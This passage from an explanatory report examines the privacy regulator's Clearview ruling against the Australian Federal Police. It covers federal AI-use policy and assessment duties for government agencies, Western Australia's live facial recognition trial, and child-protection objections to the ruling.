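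The most direct contrast with the Clearview trial is the September 2024 entry for "AFP NeoFace Investigator Reveal Facial Recognition System", a tool the AFP put through the assessment its officers skipped in 2019. The entry's title and date do not show what photographs the system searches, what risks the assessor found or whether officers were already using it.

The AFP's public account of its AI doesn't show whether it uses Reveal. The force's transparency statement, which ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Federal Police* (2026) copied in June, lists six AI capabilities it can disclose: transcription, translation, reading text from images, object recognition, 3D mapping and a large language model. Facial recognition is not among them. The AFP may not have started using Reveal, or may count it among the capabilities it keeps confidential.

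The same statement describes controls much closer to what Falk wanted than anything the AFP had in 2019. A Responsible Technology Committee weighs the legal, ethical, privacy and operational risks of information technology across the force, though it can review only the tools it hears about. The AFP has tightened its procedures for threshold assessments, the step that none of the ten Clearview users took, and has issued a national guideline that makes its rules on acquiring technology mandatory. The guideline's reach depends on whether "acquiring" includes signing up for a free trial on a personal phone, since the AFP never formally acquired Clearview.

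In its *AFP Corporate Plan 2025–26*, the Australian Federal Police promised "responsible and ethical use governance" for its investment in AI. In September 2026 it launched an AI strategy for 2026 to 2028, built around people, process, technology and partnerships. The APS AI Tracker, a website that uses a language model to summarise changes in agencies' statements, recorded new commitments the following month (*Australian Federal Police*, 2026). The AFP undertook to use well-designed and tested systems, keep human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights, and make sure staff have the skills to use AI responsibly. The tracker found no mention of a register of AI uses, which would be the nearest public equivalent of the central record that Falk said the AFP should have kept.

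These commitments are recent, so there is little evidence yet of whether the AFP is keeping them, and outsiders will be able to check only some of them. The AFP keeps certain tools secret, usually those reserved for imminent threats to life, serious crimes or national security, and a tool for finding abused children could easily qualify. The AFP says its oversight bodies, including the OAIC, have access to classified and other sensitive information.

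## What the case teaches government bodies adopting AI tools

The determination binds only the AFP, but clause 12 and APP 1.2 apply to every federal agency. The OAIC says in its briefing notes that the main purpose of a determination is education and deterrence, where the decision is likely to influence others in the sector. The steps Falk said the AFP should have taken suggest that any agency should treat a free trial as a project and check the privacy risk before anyone uploads anything. They also suggest that it should name who can approve a tool, keep a central record of tools and searches, and train the staff who will come across new tools first.

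### The current rules

Since the determination, the government has written rules on AI that address many of the same issues. The main set is the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), issued by the agency that advises the federal government on its use of technology. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and replaced a version from September 2024. The policy applies to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, but not to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The intelligence exception could put some of the AFP's work outside the policy.

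The policy's new duties start in stages. Agencies had until 15 June 2026 to settle a strategic position on AI. They have until mid-December 2026 to set up registers and staff training and to begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to check existing ones. It is therefore too early to judge how well agencies follow most of these duties.

The OAIC published advice on 21 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OAIC guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*. The advice explains how the Privacy Act applies when an organisation uses another party's AI product, including a free one. The advice is not binding, but organisations must still comply with the Act. From 10 December 2026, the law also requires privacy policies to disclose automated decisions.

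Some of these rules closely resemble Falk's four steps, but that doesn't show that her determination prompted them. The DTA presents its updated policy as building on the government's 2025 AI plan for the public service.

### A hypothetical example: case notes and a free chatbot

Suppose a federal officer who reviews hardship claims has forty pages of case notes and a meeting in an hour. The officer wants to paste the notes into a free generative AI service and ask for a timeline. The notes include the claimant's name, debts and psychiatric diagnosis, and the ages of two children.

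The OAIC's broad definition of a project covers pasting a claimant's history into an outside company's AI tool, though the officer may not think of it as a project because there is nothing to buy or install. Sending the history to an outside company is also a new way of handling it. It is debatable whether a single paste is a high privacy risk project under clause 12, but if the whole team started doing it every week, there would be a strong case for a PIA.

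The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* exempts early experiments from the DTA's policy if they do not commit an agency to anything, risk harming anyone or add privacy or security risks. The officer could therefore try the service on invented notes, if the agency allows public tools. The exemption would not cover real notes, and it would not have covered the Clearview trial once an ACCCE member uploaded a victim's photograph.

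The officer needs to check the privacy risk before pasting real information into an AI tool. For public chatbots, the Digital Transformation Agency has already done most of this work. Its *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* tells staff not to enter personal information and to assume that anything they do enter could become public. The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* recommends the same as best practice. The officer therefore doesn't need a privacy impact assessment to know not to paste personal information into a public chatbot.

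Staff could still easily get this wrong. The DTA lets them put information classified as OFFICIAL, the label for routine government business, into public tools if their agency permits it. An OFFICIAL document can still contain personal information, so an officer who checks only the classification could paste something the guidance forbids. Deleting the claimant's name might not be enough, since anyone who knows the family could recognise it from the debts, the diagnosis and the children's ages.

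An agency has to assess a tool like Clearview on its merits, because a simple ban would not work for a tool that is useless without a photograph of someone. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, the agency must check each new use against the policy's criteria and document the result. The criteria cover AI designed to use personal data and any use that could cause more than insignificant harm. If a use meets any of them, the agency must start an impact assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. The DTA also asks agencies to consider law enforcement uses especially carefully.

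Falk's approach is stricter about timing because it calls for a PIA before the trial of a high privacy risk project, and a trial can come before deployment. A team could read the DTA's rule as letting it run searches on real people before the assessment is finished. For projects without high privacy risk, an agency would be wise to set its own deadline and finish the assessment before it first uploads real data. An AI impact assessment also does not replace a PIA. The DTA designed its assessment to complement existing legal duties, and privacy is only one of the subjects it covers.

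Suppose the officer now asks for an approved way to produce the timeline. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) policy requires each agency to have an official accountable for following it, and an owner for each use within its scope. If the agency rates a use as high risk, a board or senior executive must govern it, and the agency must report the use to the DTA once it decides to deploy it. For a medium-risk use, the agency need only consider governance at that level. The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* also requires a process for adopting AI, but leaves its design to each agency. The policy therefore doesn't settle who can approve a fortnight's free trial, which was the gap Falk found in the AFP's rules. A sensible agency would give the decision to a named manager who takes advice from the privacy officer, rather than to an officer working to a deadline.

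The manager also has to answer quickly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* warns that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight", and advises agencies to allow public tools by default where appropriate. If the hypothetical officer hears only "no", or nothing for three months, the notes may end up in an app on a personal phone, which is where Clearview ended up. It is better to offer a service that the agency has already assessed, under a contract that limits what the supplier can do with the notes.

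Once the agency approves such a service, it must record the use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* requires agencies to keep an internal register of AI uses within the policy's scope and share it with the DTA every six months. This comes close to the central system that Falk wanted for investigative technology. The OAIC set up its own register only recently. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, the OAIC rewrote its public statement in October 2026 to disclose that it now uses AI, after previously saying it did not.

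A register of uses does not record each time someone uses a tool, so it would not have supplied the logs the AFP lacked. If the hypothetical agency's supplier lost its data, the agency could not work out which claimants to warn from a register entry for "summarising case notes". It would need a log of who used the service, when, and on which file. The DTA recommends monitoring and documenting use, but the policy's register requirement does not go that far.

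Training has to come before the other habits. The DTA requires agencies to train all staff in responsible AI use, but says only that they "should" add more for particular roles. A general course on AI ethics could fail staff as the AFP's privacy module did if it never covers anything like the officer's forty pages. The OAIC said the gaps in the AFP's training were particularly relevant to teams like the ACCCE, which look for new investigative methods. An agency could start by training its equivalent teams, using examples from their work.

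### Disclosing automated decisions

The new disclosure duty could apply if the service went beyond timelines and began to influence who received a hardship payment. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what personal information they use in automated decision-making and what types of decisions these systems make or substantially influence (MLex, 2026). The duty covers decisions that may significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

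This would help claimants find out that software plays a part in their cases, but it would do much less to prevent another Clearview trial, because a privacy policy describes an agency's settled practices and the ACCCE's trial was brief and informal. It is also doubtful that the duty would have covered the trial, since officers decided what to do with the search results, though a match could have influenced them heavily. An agency also cannot disclose a tool it doesn't know its staff are using, so the duty depends on the internal record.

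Agencies have a poor record of meeting an older disclosure duty. MLex reported that Elizabeth Tydd, the current Information Commissioner, said in August 2026 that only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had disclosed it as the Freedom of Information Act requires.

### Western Australia's facial recognition trial

These federal rules on agencies do not apply to state police forces. In June 2026 the Western Australia Police Force began a trial of live facial recognition from a marked van, using technology from the Japanese company NEC. Unlike a Clearview search, which starts with one chosen photograph, a live system compares the faces of people who pass its cameras with a watchlist, so it processes the faces of many people whom the police have no reason to look for.

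*Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the state's privacy commissioner was not involved in planning the trial. By August, the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates were calling the consultation that had taken place rushed and inadequate, and the police also faced criticism over their privacy impact assessment, according to *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* (Burt, 2026). The OAIC's guidance on AI products suggests one reason to involve Aboriginal people early: the data behind AI systems often does not represent First Nations people properly, which can make the results less reliable for them.

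Any duty to assess the van would have to come from state law. Western Australia passed the Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act in 2024, but the dispute over the trial does not show that the police breached it. Federal privacy law may still apply to a private supplier, as it did to Clearview.

The AFP had not done a privacy impact assessment (PIA), so Falk could find a breach without judging the quality of one. The Western Australian dispute, by contrast, is over whether the police did their PIA well enough and heard from the right people in time. A federal agency that treats a PIA as a form to complete could satisfy an auditor's checklist and still face the same dispute.

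### The objection from child protection

According to the OAIC's briefing notes, Colm Gannon, chief executive of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children Australia, told a Senate committee on 19 November 2025 that police were less able to identify victims and perpetrators of child abuse "due to certain decisions that were made by the OAIC", which prevented them from using relevant technology. He also indicated that privacy was taking priority over the rights of children. The agency he was criticising wrote this summary, which runs to only a few lines, so it may not convey his argument fully or fairly.

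Police evidence at the same hearing shows why the argument deserves serious consideration. AFP Deputy Commissioner Ian McCartney said online child sexual exploitation "is not getting better; it's getting worse", according to *Chapter 2* of the Parliament of Australia's inquiry report. Commander Helen Schneider said the AFP's investigations into abuse in childcare typically begin with material found online, which officers then trace to people in Australia. An officer may have a clear picture of a child's face but not know who the child is. A tool that searches the open web by face could produce a name or a location within minutes. If the officer cannot use it, the abuse may continue, and nobody outside the investigation will know that a search might have ended it.

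Any delay does more harm because there are so many reports. Andrew Wallace MP's *Senate hearing exposes child protection roadblocks* (2025), an opposition media release, put the number of online exploitation reports at more than 82,000 in a year. In the same release, the committee's chair, Liberal senator Maria Kovacic, said that "police can't access the tools they need". But Schneider also called for more prevention, telling the senators that investigators "can't keep playing whack-a-mole". Better identification tools would still help the children whom prevention failed to protect.

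The OAIC does not name Gannon's "certain decisions" in its summary. The OAIC included that summary in its briefing on Clearview, which suggests that it took him to mean the determination against the company, the one against the AFP, or both. The two determinations have very different effects on what police can do.

The AFP determination did not take Clearview away from investigators. ACCCE members stopped using it in January 2020, and by March Clearview had stopped offering trials to Australian police and had blocked logins from Australian internet addresses. Both events came before either ruling, although the OAIC had already begun asking questions, and its scrutiny may have influenced the company. Falk's order to the AFP did not ban such tools, so it burdens investigators only with the time and effort that an assessment takes.

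The objection applies better to the ruling against Clearview. Gannon can fairly say that this ruling discourages police from using a tool that might identify a victim. If the company obeyed Falk's order to delete Australians' faces, an Australian officer searching for an Australian child would be less likely to find a match. An agency wanting to use Clearview today would also have to explain why it was relying on a database that the regulator had found unlawful.

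Falk considered the possible benefits in that case but, according to barnoldlaw, found that the effects on privacy were not necessary, legitimate and proportionate, having regard to any benefits to the public. One of her reasons was the danger to children themselves, whose pictures were in the database and could be searched by its users. People can reasonably disagree with her on the balance, because the loss of privacy is spread across millions of people, most of whom will never notice it, while the harm to an unidentified victim is extreme. The number of children whom police failed to identify because of a ruling would do most to settle the disagreement, but the OAIC's summary of Gannon's evidence does not include it.

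Falk and her critics are closer on facial recognition in general than the exchange suggests. She had accepted that the technology might benefit the public with appropriate safeguards. The Senate committee took a similar position in its March 2026 report, *Quality and safety of Australia's early childhood education and care system* (Parliament of Australia, 2026). It asked the government to consider reforms that would let police use facial recognition to identify victims of child sexual assault quickly, subject to "appropriate legislative guardrails and oversight mechanisms".

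The recommendation does not change the law, and the committee was divided on party lines. Brown's *Greater police powers urged for childcare sector safety* reports that Labor senators accused the Coalition of ignoring a significant amount of evidence in favour of bipartisan child safety reforms. Their complaint was about the whole report, so it doesn't show whether they opposed facial recognition for this purpose. Legislation could still address Gannon's objection more directly than a PIA can. Parliament could decide whether police may search a database of scraped photographs to find an abused child, and who must approve and check those searches.
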